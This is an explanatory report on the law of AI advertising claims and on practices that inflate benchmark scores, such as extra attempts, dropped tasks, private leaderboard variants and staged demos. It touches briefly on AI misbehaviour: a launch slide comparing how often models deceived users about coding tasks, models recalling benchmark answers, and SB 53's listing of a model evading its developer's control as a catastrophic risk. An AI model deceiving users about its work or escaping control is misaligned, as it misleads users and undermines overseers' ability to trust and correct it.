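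| "Makes fewer mistakes than any other contract assistant" | A factual claim about every competitor | Tests of all significant rivals, in their current versions, on the kinds of contract that customers use |
| "In our May test on 500 leases, it missed 1% of termination clauses; the three rivals we tested missed 4%, 6% and 7%" | A factual claim about one test | Records of that test, including how Tarnwick chose the leases, set up the rival products and checked the answers |

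The third version needs the most evidence. The fourth is more precise but claims much less, so one fair, well-run test could support it if the leases tested resembled buyers' contracts. A cautious lawyer may still prefer the first, which gives buyers almost no information.

Context can also turn puffery into a factual claim. In *Pizza Hut v. Papa John's* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was only an opinion on its own, but became a misleading statement of fact when Papa John's ran it with advertisements comparing its sauce and dough with Pizza Hut's. Pizza Hut still lost because it had not proved that the claim influenced customers. If Tarnwick printed "the most reliable on the market" above a chart of benchmark scores, readers would probably take the chart as proof of the slogan.

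The FTC is slower to act over cheap products that people buy often and can easily judge for themselves, since a seller who lies about them loses repeat customers. A contract assistant is nearly the opposite kind of product. A client may discover a missed termination clause only years later, when trying to leave the contract.

### Competitors, customers and the industry's own reviewers

Under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law, a business can sue a rival over false or misleading statements of fact in commercial advertising, without waiting for the FTC to act. The business must show that the statement deceived, or tended to deceive, a substantial part of its audience, and that the deception was material. It must also show that the statement entered interstate commerce and injured the business or was likely to.

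If a claim is literally false, such as "AI-powered" for a product that contains no AI, a court can presume that it deceived people. If the company uses a looser word such as "smart", a competitor that sues usually has to pay for a consumer survey to prove what buyers took the word to mean. Competitors generally have to prove that a claim is false, whereas the FTC can act against a company that had no adequate evidence for it. A rival that suspects Tarnwick invented its 99% figure would therefore need to run its own tests, and Tarnwick's terms of use might forbid it to publish the results.

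A court can award the rival its losses, the advertiser's profits from the claim and the cost of corrective advertising. Before trial, it can also order the advertiser to stop using the claim. Troutman considers this order often the most important remedy commercially, because a company forced to withdraw a campaign mid-launch may prefer to settle.

Ordinary customers can't use the Lanham Act, but nearly every state has a consumer protection law. State attorneys general can seek refunds under these laws, and their role has grown since 2021, when the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to recover money through the federal courts. Buyers can also bring class actions, in which a few people sue for everyone in the same position. In May 2026 Apple agreed to a proposed $250 million settlement with iPhone buyers over AI features it advertised before they were ready.

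The advertising industry also reviews claims itself. The National Advertising Division (NAD), which belongs to the nonprofit BBB National Programs, examines whether national advertising is truthful and accurate. It has no power to compel anyone, but it publishes its decisions and can refer an uncooperative advertiser to the FTC. Fleischaker (2026), in *"Operation AI Comply" 2 Years Later*, notes that regulators and plaintiffs' lawyers draw on these decisions. She lists three faults that the NAD keeps finding in AI advertising:

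- Companies market features as available before they have released them.
- Promotional demonstrations suggest a level of performance that the product can't consistently deliver.
- Claims about productivity rest on what users feel rather than on measurement.

The last mistake is easy to make in good faith. If Tarnwick surveys its customers and they report saving two hours a day, it can truthfully advertise that they reported it. To advertise that the assistant "saves lawyers two hours a day," Tarnwick would need to time lawyers doing comparable work with and without it.

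### California's rule on catastrophic risk

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, fits safety claims better than a test based on consumers' choices. The law took effect in January 2026. It bans developers of the models trained with the most computing power from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models, or about how the developers manage it. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million also must not mislead people about whether it is following its own safety framework.

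The law's definition of catastrophic risk covers only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed type, such as help with making a biological weapon, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. A false statement that a chatbot is safe for teenagers would normally fall outside the rule, although general consumer law could still apply.

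The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. An executive who sincerely believed that a model was harmless, but had ignored the company's own test results, might not meet the second condition. Only the state attorney general can seek the penalty, which applies to the larger developers and can reach $1 million per violation.

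A ban on misleading statements could reward silence, because a sentence that a company never publishes can't be misleading. Lawyers who fear a penalty may delete a candid paragraph about an uncertain risk along with a false one. The good-faith exemption reduces this danger but doesn't remove it, since nobody knows in advance what a court would consider reasonable, and deleting the paragraph avoids the risk.

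SB 53 partly addresses the objection by also making some silence illegal. Large developers must publish a safety framework and, when they release a new frontier model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. Failing to publish a required document can bring the same maximum penalty as a false statement. But these requirements are a minimum, and companies may redact material to protect trade secrets or security. A developer could still publish a thin summary, turn down interviews and stop volunteering the awkward details that some system cards contain.

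The size of the penalty further weakens the objection. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year, and a far smaller share for the largest developers. It seems unlikely to change what a company discloses, though the publicity from a state lawsuit might. Companies were also becoming less open before SB 53 took effect, as falling scores on Stanford's transparency index showed. Comparing safety reports published before and after January 2026 would be a better test of whether the ban has made companies less open.

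### What the FTC has enforced

The FTC (2024) launched Operation AI Comply, a campaign against misleading AI claims, on 25 September 2024 with five actions. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". EPIC's *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) lists the defendants as DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, the FBA Machine and Rytr.

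Three of the five were familiar schemes with AI added to the pitch. The FTC's case against Ascend Ecom, for instance, would have looked much the same without AI. The agency accused the company of using deceptive earnings claims to sell "risk free" business opportunities supposedly powered by AI, refusing to honour its money-back guarantees, and threatening customers to stop them publishing truthful reviews.

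DoNotPay advertised a chatbot that could provide legal services with the expertise of a human lawyer, and the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether it could. Because the comparison with a human lawyer was testable, DoNotPay needed to test it. According to the FTC's *Operation AI Comply* (2024), a staff summary of the cases, the settlement required DoNotPay to pay $193,000, stop misleading people and tell certain subscribers about the case.

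Lawyers disagree about how many cases have followed. Troutman counts 13 FTC actions over AI washing up to August 2026. Fleischaker, writing nine days earlier, counted more than a dozen in 2025 alone, which would make at least 18 with the original five. They are probably counting different things. Mufarrige, for example, lists the FTC's $17 million settlement with Cleo AI among its actions on AI, though Cleo is a cash-advance company.

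The FTC's campaign continued after the change of administration in January 2025. That year it acted against Workado and against Click Profit, which promised people thousands of dollars a month from an "AI-powered system". It also sued Air AI, which sold small businesses a conversational AI that it claimed could replace customer service staff. In August 2026 the FTC (2026) finalised orders requiring Cox Media Group and two other firms to pay $930,000 in total over an AI marketing service called "Active Listening".

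Many of these companies sold to other businesses, and Fleischaker concludes that the FTC expects the same evidence for claims made to businesses as to consumers. Tarnwick could not defend its sales deck by arguing that law firms should know better than to believe it.

None of these defendants develops frontier models. The FTC has ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, to explain how they monitor the effects of companion chatbots on children, but the orders are for a study and involve no allegation of deception. The enforcement record is therefore a good guide to what happens when a company invents an accuracy figure or promises easy profits, but a much weaker guide to how the FTC would treat a leading developer that published a true benchmark score obtained under flattering conditions.

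### Why the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant that could produce unlimited customer reviews from very little input. In 2024 the FTC argued that selling the tool was an unfair practice. It also argued that Rytr was liable under the "means and instrumentalities" doctrine, which covers suppliers who help others deceive people. The settlement order banned Rytr from selling any service that generated reviews or testimonials.

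Two Republican commissioners, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, had voted against the case. They argued that the FTC had shown only possible injury to consumers and had given too little weight to the tool's benefits. They also objected that nobody had accused Rytr itself of making a false statement. Ferguson later became chairman, and on 22 December 2025 the FTC set the order aside by a vote of 2 to 0, with Rytr's consent. The FTC said that the original complaint had not described a violation of the law, and that the order placed an undue burden on AI innovation, contrary to the Trump administration's AI Action Plan.

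The politics and the legal reasoning are hard to separate. The plan, published in July 2025, directed the FTC to review its existing orders and remove those that burdened AI, and Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* describes the Rytr decision as the first result. But the dissenters had already made their legal objections in September 2024.

The decision also narrowed the doctrine for later cases. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Rewriting Rytr*, the FTC now recognises three situations in which a supplier is liable: it provides deceptive marketing material that sellers use on consumers, its product is inherently deceptive, or it knows or has reason to know that a particular customer will use the product to break the law. Reed Smith expected the FTC to use the doctrine less. Fleischaker has since described a revival of the doctrine in cases against vendors that supplied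 deceptive sales material, the first of those situations. Tarnwick would risk liability if it gave its resellers a script with a false accuracy figure, but it would probably not be liable merely because a customer used the assistant to draft a dishonest letter.

When the FTC withdrew its order against Rytr, it did not relax the rules on capability claims, because nobody had accused Rytr of exaggerating what its product could do. About half an hour after announcing the decision, the FTC said it had warned ten companies about possible violations of its rule against fake reviews.

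### The dispute over "suppressed accuracy"

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to apply its deception test to how companies train their models. President Trump had ordered the agency in December 2025 to address state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI. In the resulting *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the FTC bases its reasoning on the companies' marketing. It says AI companies have told the public, directly or by implication, that their systems try to give the best answer they can, and that reasonable users rely on this. A company may therefore be deceiving users if it deliberately steers its system away from a correct answer to serve another aim without telling them.

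The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Seeks Comment on AI Accuracy Policy Statement* (2026) explains that the FTC's proposal excludes hallucinations, the false answers that models produce because of their technical limits. The FTC's example of conduct the proposal would cover is a developer that trains a model to correct what it believes are "historical injustices" in the facts. A company could do this if it told users clearly. A notice in the terms of service would not be enough, and the disclosure would have to be more prominent the further the model departed from what users expect.

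The proposal singles out Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. The FTC argues that a company might alter correct results to avoid liability under the act for outcomes that disadvantage a protected group, and that complying with a state law would be no defence to a federal charge of deception. The FTC calls the act "recently revised" in its summary, while Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported that the state had already repealed the regulations in question.

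In *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), the three advocacy groups asked the FTC to withdraw the proposal. They accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a system that diagnoses a disease, because doctors can establish the right answer. They argue that a general chatbot has no such baseline. Developers must choose which answers to reward to make it useful at all, so there is no unaltered model that the FTC could tell them to return to. The groups also argue that these choices are protected speech. They compare the proposal to making newspapers either change their editorial practices or carry a permanent disclaimer, and they warn that a later FTC could use the same power over answers about vaccines or the climate.

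In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center disputed the factual premise that correcting a system's bias makes it less accurate. Sometimes correcting bias plainly improves accuracy, as when a hiring tool has been marking down good applicants because few people like them were hired in the past. The FTC is worried about the opposite case, in which a company suppresses a correct result to even out the figures. Whether a given adjustment makes a system more or less accurate depends on the system, so a general policy can't settle it.

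Some critics of the proposal share its opposition to state rules. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, told the FTC that bills such as Colorado's SB 26-189 would violate developers' free speech by forcing them to train models in a particular way or add commentary to the models' answers. But Cato also described OpenAI's decision to make a model less flattering to users as a subjective editorial choice, which fits poorly with a policy that treats steering as potentially deceptive.

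The proposal is also weak under the FTC's own 1983 test. Fentonmiller (2026), in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, objects that it does not identify a single false advertisement or deceived consumer. If a company had advertised its model as politically neutral while secretly training it to favour one side, the claim would be express and the case fairly simple. Instead, the FTC is relying on an implied promise it reads into general marketing about helpful, reliable assistants, and it has said it may need evidence of what consumers actually understood for claims of this kind.

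The proposal is not a binding rule, and no final version appears to have followed since the comment period closed on 31 July 2026. It still affects how a careful company would write about its products, because the FTC quoted AI companies' marketing as evidence of what they had promised. The FTC might treat "the best answer, every time" as a statement about how a company trained its model, even if the company's lawyer had approved the phrase as puffery.

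## Turning test results into a headline number

Most disputes over AI benchmark scores are about real measurements. The developer picks the benchmark, the number of attempts, the settings and tools, and the tasks to leave out, and the same model would have scored differently with other choices. The developer also decides which rivals to show and how to draw the chart.

### One model, five scores

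Suppose Tarnwick tests its model on 500 tasks. The model always solves the 200 easiest, solves each of the next 200 half the time, and never solves the 100 hardest. With one attempt per task, it solves 300 on average, a score of 60%.

Tarnwick could instead allow four attempts and count a task as solved if any succeeds. The model then misses an uncertain task only if it fails all four attempts, which happens one time in sixteen. It solves 187.5 of the uncertain tasks on average, and the score rises to 77.5%. Tarnwick could also leave out 50 of the hard tasks because they would not run properly on its computers.

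| How Tarnwick scores the test | Average result | Published score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt at every task | 300 of 500 | 60% |
| One attempt, leaving out 50 hard tasks | 300 of 450 | 66.7% |
| Any success in four attempts | 387.5 of 500 | 77.5% |
| Most common of 64 answers | Up to 400 of 500 | Up to 80% |
| Any success in four attempts, leaving out 50 hard tasks | 387.5 of 450 | 86.1% |

The fourth row uses a method that developers call consensus, or cons@64. The model answers each question 64 times, and the tester scores only the most common answer. The right answer nearly always wins the vote if it recurs while the wrong answers vary, but voting helps little or not at all if the model keeps making the same mistake.

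Whether extra attempts are fair depends on what the buyer can do with them. A programmer can try four versions of a bug fix and keep the one that works, so a score for any success in four attempts may describe real use quite well. A lawyer who gets four different readings of a termination clause can't tell which is right without reading the contract, so the useful figure for the lawyer is 60%. Any customer can use consensus, because counting votes doesn't require knowing the right answer, but the customer has to pay for 64 answers.

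Even the 60% is uncertain. If the 500 tasks are a random sample of the work customers might want done, the standard formula for a 95% margin of error, 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 500), gives about four percentage points either way. A rival that scores 63% may be no better. Repeating the test on the same 500 tasks also moves the score, by up to about three points either way, because the model passes some tasks on one run and fails them on another. If Tarnwick ran the whole test five times and published the best run, its score would rise by about 1.6 points on average without any improvement in the model.

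### Which test, which settings, which rivals

OpenAI's launch post *Introducing GPT‑5 for developers* (2025) discloses many of these choices, so a reader can see how they shaped the message. The text highlights a score of 96.7% on the telecom part of Tau2-bench, which tests how well a model handles customer service with software tools. A table at the end also gives scores for the other two parts. GPT-5 scored 62.6% on the airline part, behind OpenAI's older o3 at 64.8%, and led o3 by less than a point on the retail part.

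The choice of comparison matters as much. OpenAI announced that GPT-5 made about 80% fewer factual errors than o3 on two sets of factual questions. The table reports three error rates for these questions. GPT-4.1, another older OpenAI model, did slightly better than GPT-5 on two of them (0.7% against 1.0%, and 1.1% against 1.2%) and clearly worse on the third (6.7% against 2.8%). The claim about o3 is true, but o3 was easy to improve on because it made unusually many errors, 23.5% on that third measure. All eight models in the table are from OpenAI.

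OpenAI tested GPT-5 at high "reasoning effort", a setting that lets the model work longer before answering, while customers get medium unless they change it. On one test, OpenAI also replaced the usual automatic grader after finding that it often marked answers wrongly. The new grader may well be more accurate, but its score can't be compared directly with the scores rivals got from the old one. In a footnote to *Introducing GPT-5*, its general announcement, OpenAI warns readers not to compare maths scores earned with tools against scores earned without them.

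A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real problems from open-source software, which a model must solve by changing the code so that hidden tests pass. OpenAI reported a score of 71.0% for GPT-5 mini, one of its smaller models. The same model scored 59.9% on a leaderboard run by the benchmark's developers, where models work only through a command line, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. The effort settings may also have differed, so the 11-point gap can't be attributed to tools alone. When Epoch AI, a research institute that runs its own tests, upgraded its tools, test environments and token limits in February 2026, models' scores improved significantly.

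### Grok 3 and the missing score

In February 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, launched Grok 3, which it advertised as the "world's smartest AI". Its launch chart showed Grok 3 beating OpenAI's o3-mini-high on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. According to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading*, an OpenAI employee objected that xAI had left out o3-mini-high's score at cons@64, although the chart used that method for Grok. Cons@64 takes a model's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem. Tech Edition reported that on first attempts both versions of Grok 3 scored below o3-mini-high, and the larger one also scored slightly below OpenAI's older o1 at a medium setting.

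Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, called the accusation "Completely Wrong" and said xAI had used the same method as OpenAI. OpenAI had mixed single-attempt and 64-attempt scores in an earlier chart. But Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* points out that OpenAI did so to show that o3-mini-high, with one attempt, beat o1 even when o1 had 64. xAI instead gave the extra attempts to the model it was selling.

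Babuschkin's defence is therefore weak, though his critics' preferred comparison has problems too. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a single question changes the score by more than three percentage points. First-attempt scores also leave out how much computing each model used, and some participants in the argument thought no comparison could be fair without that.

### Llama 4 and the model that topped the chart

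Meta's dispute two months later was about which model had earned the score. LMArena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into a rating. When Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, announced Llama 4 in April 2025, he praised the Maverick model's performance relative to its cost and cited an "experimental chat version" that had scored 1417 on LMArena. The programmer Willison reproduces the announcement in *Llama 4*.

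Developers who downloaded Maverick got a different version from the experimental one on LMArena. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Meta's spokesperson replied that the company experiments with "all types of custom variants". The site's rules did not explicitly prohibit what Meta did, according to The Verge Today's *Meta llama 4 maverick benchmarks gaming*. Al-Dahle also rejected broader allegations of cheating as "simply not true", according to Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations*.

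LMArena then ranked the downloadable version below models that had been out for months, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*, which quotes a social media post placing it 32nd. Meta had partly disclosed the difference by using the word "experimental" in its announcement, but readers would have needed to know that this meant a separate model. The experimental model's rating was no evidence of what Maverick's buyers would get.

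Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before releasing Llama 4, and that Google had tested 10 between January and March. The site let companies keep these results private and publish only the model they preferred. The researchers, several of whom worked for Cohere, a competitor of both companies, argued that this inflates ratings. A model's measured rating is its true quality plus some luck in the voting, so the highest of many ratings probably overstates that model's quality. Tarnwick would get the same benefit from publishing the best of its five runs.

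*The Leaderboard Illusion* checked this on the real Chatbot Arena site by entering one Cohere model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena's *Our response* disputes much of this. The margins of error on the two identical copies overlap, so Arena regards the 17-point gap as ordinary noise. That is correct, but a company that can choose between the two scores still gains by picking the higher one. Arena's better argument is that new votes after a model's release gradually remove the effect of luck. It calculates that the advantage is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and shrinks as more votes arrive.

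The two sides disagree widely about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated a gain of roughly 100 points from 10 variants in one passage and 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objects that the size of the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants would differ. On the usual rating scale, an 11-point lead means that voters prefer the leading model in about 52 of every 100 contests, and a 100-point lead means about 64. Arena's 11-point figure seems the better guide to the effect of luck alone, because the simulation can produce almost any number.

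Companies also gain by finding the variant that voters like best. Arena considers this a real improvement and a service to users, which it is if the company releases that variant, but Meta released a different one.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said its testing policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer could enter as many variants as Arena's system could handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since the start of 2025. If a company had tested more than ten variants at once, Arena promised to mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in, though a launch-day announcement would come before those votes.

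### The GPT-5 charts and the 23 missing tasks

In its GPT-5 launch livestream on 7 August 2025, OpenAI showed a bar chart of scores on SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 scored 74.9%, o3 69.1% and GPT-4o 30.8%, but the bars for o3 and GPT-4o were the same height. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) pointed out that another bar, labelled 52.8%, was taller than the one labelled 69.1%. A viewer going by the bars would have thought GPT-5 was far ahead of o3, when its lead was less than six points.

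A second slide compared how often the models deceived users about coding tasks. It listed GPT-5 at 50.0% and o3 at 47.4%, but drew GPT-5's bar much shorter. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected GPT-5's figure to 16.5%, which fits the bar. Sam Altman wrote that "we screwed up the bar charts in the livestream overnight" and had also got numbers wrong on another slide. Tech.co's *OpenAI Apologizes for 'Mega Chart Screwup' from GPT-5 Launch* quotes him and the company's apology for an "unintentional chart crime".

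The first mistake made GPT-5 look better than it was and the second overstated its deception rate, which suggests haste more than a plan to mislead. Still, nobody who could have stopped the slides compared the labels with the bars. PC Gamer found the original video, with its mistakes, still on YouTube after OpenAI had corrected the charts on its website.

A correctly drawn chart can exaggerate too. GPT-5's closest competitor, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, scored 74.5%, only 0.4 points lower. On a chart whose vertical axis starts at 74%, GPT-5's bar would be almost twice as tall as Claude's.

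That small lead drew attention to a footnote. OpenAI had run only 477 of the 500 tasks, and critics, including Musk, wondered whether it had dropped the ones GPT-5 couldn't solve. OpenAI listed all 23 missing tasks in its developer post and said their solutions did not reliably pass on its systems. GPT-5's score would have been about 71.5% if it had failed all of them and about 76% if it had solved them all. The post does not give the lower figure, although OpenAI had published one for an earlier model. OpenAI's *GPT-4.1* reports that the model's score of 54.6% would fall to 52.1% if the missing tasks counted as failures.

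Leaving out tasks was common. Anthropic used 489 of the 500 tasks for Claude Sonnet 3.7, but all 500 for later releases. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that don't run reliably on its own systems, and says that at least one model had already solved 11 of them elsewhere. Dropping those 16 would change GPT-5 mini's leaderboard score only from 59.9% to 59.8%. So tasks that fail to run aren't simply the hardest ones, and the 23 omissions probably raised GPT-5's score much less than the pessimistic figure implies. But a lead of 0.4 points is about two tasks in 500, so even a small effect could have reversed it. The sampling error on either score is about ten times as large as the lead, so the evidence supported a tie.

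### FrontierMath and three scores for o3

Another headline result came from a test that OpenAI had funded. In November 2024, Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath, a collection of extremely difficult mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. The following month OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored 25.2%, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. The public did not learn about the funding until then, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

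Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* states that OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems. OpenAI had access to the questions and solutions, except that it would not receive the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising. Epoch needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement, and many of the contributing mathematicians did not know about these arrangements. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

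An OpenAI employee said the company had not used any FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3, and no public evidence contradicts this. But OpenAI had the test's answers, and readers of the 25.2% headline in December did not know that they were relying on the company not to use them.

The score caused a second argument in April 2025, when OpenAI released o3 and Epoch's own test gave about 10%. The previous December, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, had said that o3 could pass 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI let the model use a great deal of computing power on each problem. He had therefore stated the main condition publicly. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* also noted that OpenAI's December results included a lower-bound score.

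Epoch suggested that differences in testing and a newer version of the problem set might explain part of the gap. According to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*, Wenda Zhou of OpenAI gave another reason, saying the company had tuned the released o3 for cost and everyday usefulness, so it differed from the model in the December demonstration. As with Llama 4, the record score came from a version that customers could not use.

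OpenAI's table for the GPT-5 launch then gave o3 a third score, 15.8%, at high effort and with a programming tool. GPT-5 scored 26.3%, which is a large improvement on 15.8% but looks like almost no progress in eight months when compared with the December headline. In June 2026 Epoch AI updated FrontierMath to address errors in 42% of the problems, so scores from before and after the update aren't directly comparable.

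### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Benchmarks also become less useful over time. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having experts check 1,699 problems from an older test and keep 500 good ones. Developers then reported scores on it at nearly every major launch. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped using it and urged other companies to do the same.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons, the first of which is faulty marking. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, with at least six experienced engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the task description never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and so rejected working fixes. Others checked for features that the model had no reason to build.

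The second reason is that models had seen the answers. The tasks come from public software projects, which AI developers also use to train their models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash) about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original human fix or exact details of the task in at least some cases. Because GPT-5 could see the answers while it asked, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much.

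OpenAI competes with the other two companies and has an interest in which test the industry uses. Its case is more convincing because some of the strongest evidence comes from its own models. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the model's working notes mentioned a software feature that the hidden tests required but the task description did not.

Later scores support the diagnosis. The flaws affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, well above Epoch's earlier estimate of 5 to 10%. If those tasks were impossible without inside knowledge, a model without it could score at most about 84%. By September 2026, the outside tester Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% in its *SWE-bench Verified* ranking, with models from DeepSeek and OpenAI just above 96%. If Vals ran all 500 tasks, Claude passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have remembered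 the fixes or guessed the missing requirements, or OpenAI's engineers may have judged some tasks too harshly. Vals has stopped running the test on new models because scores are so close to the maximum.

### Launch tables in 2026

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, as the replacement. In June 2026, Wombatech's *SWE-bench Pro* listed three different figures that people were quoting as the best score. Claude Fable 5 scored 80.3% with Anthropic's own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and feeds results back to it. GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on Scale AI's public leaderboard, which uses a standard setup. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.1% on Scale's private set of tasks. Wombatech attributes the spread to scaffolds and task sets, but the scores also come from three different models, so we can't tell how much Anthropic's scaffold added.

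xAI's launch of Grok 4.6 in August 2026 was more candid than its launch of Grok 3. Its page included a table of ten benchmarks and four models, with the best score on each in bold, and seven of the ten bold scores belonged to competitors. The blog Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* had expected to find cherry-picking and did not. A footnote discloses that xAI took competitors' scores from their own announcements or from public results, using whichever was highest. That is generous to the competitors, but it means the table sets side by side scores that different testers may have obtained with different tools, effort settings and numbers of attempts.

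## Demonstrations, product names, promised features and claimed discoveries

Companies also make capability claims without benchmark scores. They film a product at work, give it a name that describes what it does, advertise a feature before it is ready, or announce that a model has made a discovery. Nobody can check these claims by rerunning a benchmark, so the truth tends to come out in other ways, often through someone who happens to know the subject well.

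### Google's Gemini video

On 6 December 2023 Google introduced its Gemini model with a video called "Hands on with Gemini", in which the model appears to watch and reply at once as a person talks to it, draws, handles objects and plays games. The BBC reported in *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better* that Google had typed the prompts and supplied still images.

This staging changed what the model seemed able to do. In the video, the presenter squeezes a rubber duck and remarks on the squeak, and Gemini identifies the material. The model had actually been given a photograph and a sentence about the squeak. Gemini also appears to invent a geography game when the presenter puts down a world map and asks for an idea, but Google had written the rules and shown the model one wrong answer and one right one.

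Google published much of this on the day of the launch. *How it's Made* (Chen, 2023), a post on Google's developer blog, gives the prompts behind several scenes. For a trick in which a ball moves between three cups, Google told the model where the ball started and gave it two worked examples of how to record a swap. Chen, a creative director at Google, admitted that the model sometimes lost track when someone swapped two empty cups. When he showed it photographs of a hand one at a time, it mistook a fist for a person knocking on a wooden door. It recognised rock, paper, scissors only when he showed it the pictures together and hinted that they showed a game.

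Few viewers would have found that post. According to the law firm Kelley Drye, a caption at the start of the video read "Sequences shortened throughout". It also describes a note in the description, hidden until the viewer clicked "more", which disclosed that Google had cut the delays and shortened the answers, and a link beside the note to Chen's post. Someone who read both notices but didn't follow the link would still have believed that Gemini was watching live video. The notices may even have made the video more misleading, because they implied that Google had changed only the timing.

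Bloomberg Opinion drew attention to the difference, and Google confirmed it to the BBC but did not accept that the video was misleading. Five days after the launch, Sissie Hsiao, the vice president in charge of Google's chatbot, told a conference that the video was "completely real" and that all its prompts and responses were real (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, said Google had made the video to inspire developers. He also posted a recording of the model responding to a mix of images and text (The Decoder, 2023).

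Hsiao's defence is partly right, since Gemini did produce the answers. But the presenter's request for a game idea differs from the prompt Chen's post gives for the map game, so it is hard to see how all the prompts could have been real. Her defence also doesn't address the main complaint, which was about how people could use the product. The impressive part was live conversation about moving images, and the model in the video wasn't doing that.

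In 2024 the NAD, the advertising industry's own reviewer, examined the video as part of its routine monitoring. Google agreed to unlist it, which removed it from search results, and to show it only alongside Chen's post. The NAD accepted this and closed the case without deciding whether the original had misled anyone. The correction seems to have caused Google some embarrassment but no financial loss.

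The NAD has been more specific in other cases. Advertising Week describes one about a Horizon Brands baby monitor whose detection features worked only if the camera was close enough and the image detailed enough. The NAD wanted the company to disclose both conditions clearly. It also asked Microsoft to disclose the limits of its Business Chat tool, but only those the NAD thought would matter to customers.

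The same distinction would help Tarnwick if it filmed a demonstration of its contract assistant. Cutting a 20-second wait would probably need only a short caption. If staff had retyped a blurred lease because the assistant couldn't read the scan, a caption saying the film had been shortened would not be enough. Tarnwick would need to say on screen that staff had retyped the lease, or film one that the assistant could read.

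### Tesla's "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

A product's name is harder to qualify than a video because people repeat the name without the small print. Tesla has sold driver-assistance software as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving". The software can do much of the driving, but the driver must supervise it and remains responsible for the car.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses car makers and dealers in the state, began investigating these names in 2021. It also objected to Tesla's website describing a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The DMV's *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025) states that the cars could not drive themselves when the advertisements appeared and still could not in December 2025.

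Tesla made two main arguments at a hearing in June 2024, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). It said it had repeatedly told drivers that they must supervise the car. It also said that "capability" described what the cars would do after future software updates, not what they could already do. The judge, Juliet Cox, refused to dismiss the case.

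After a five-day hearing in July 2025, an administrative law judge, who decides disputes between state agencies and businesses they regulate, ruled against Tesla on both names. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* quotes the main findings, though the car-news site is openly hostile to Tesla on the subject. The judge found that the name "Full Self-Driving" was "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual", and that "Autopilot" was not plainly false but could lead a reasonable person to think the driver need not pay constant attention.

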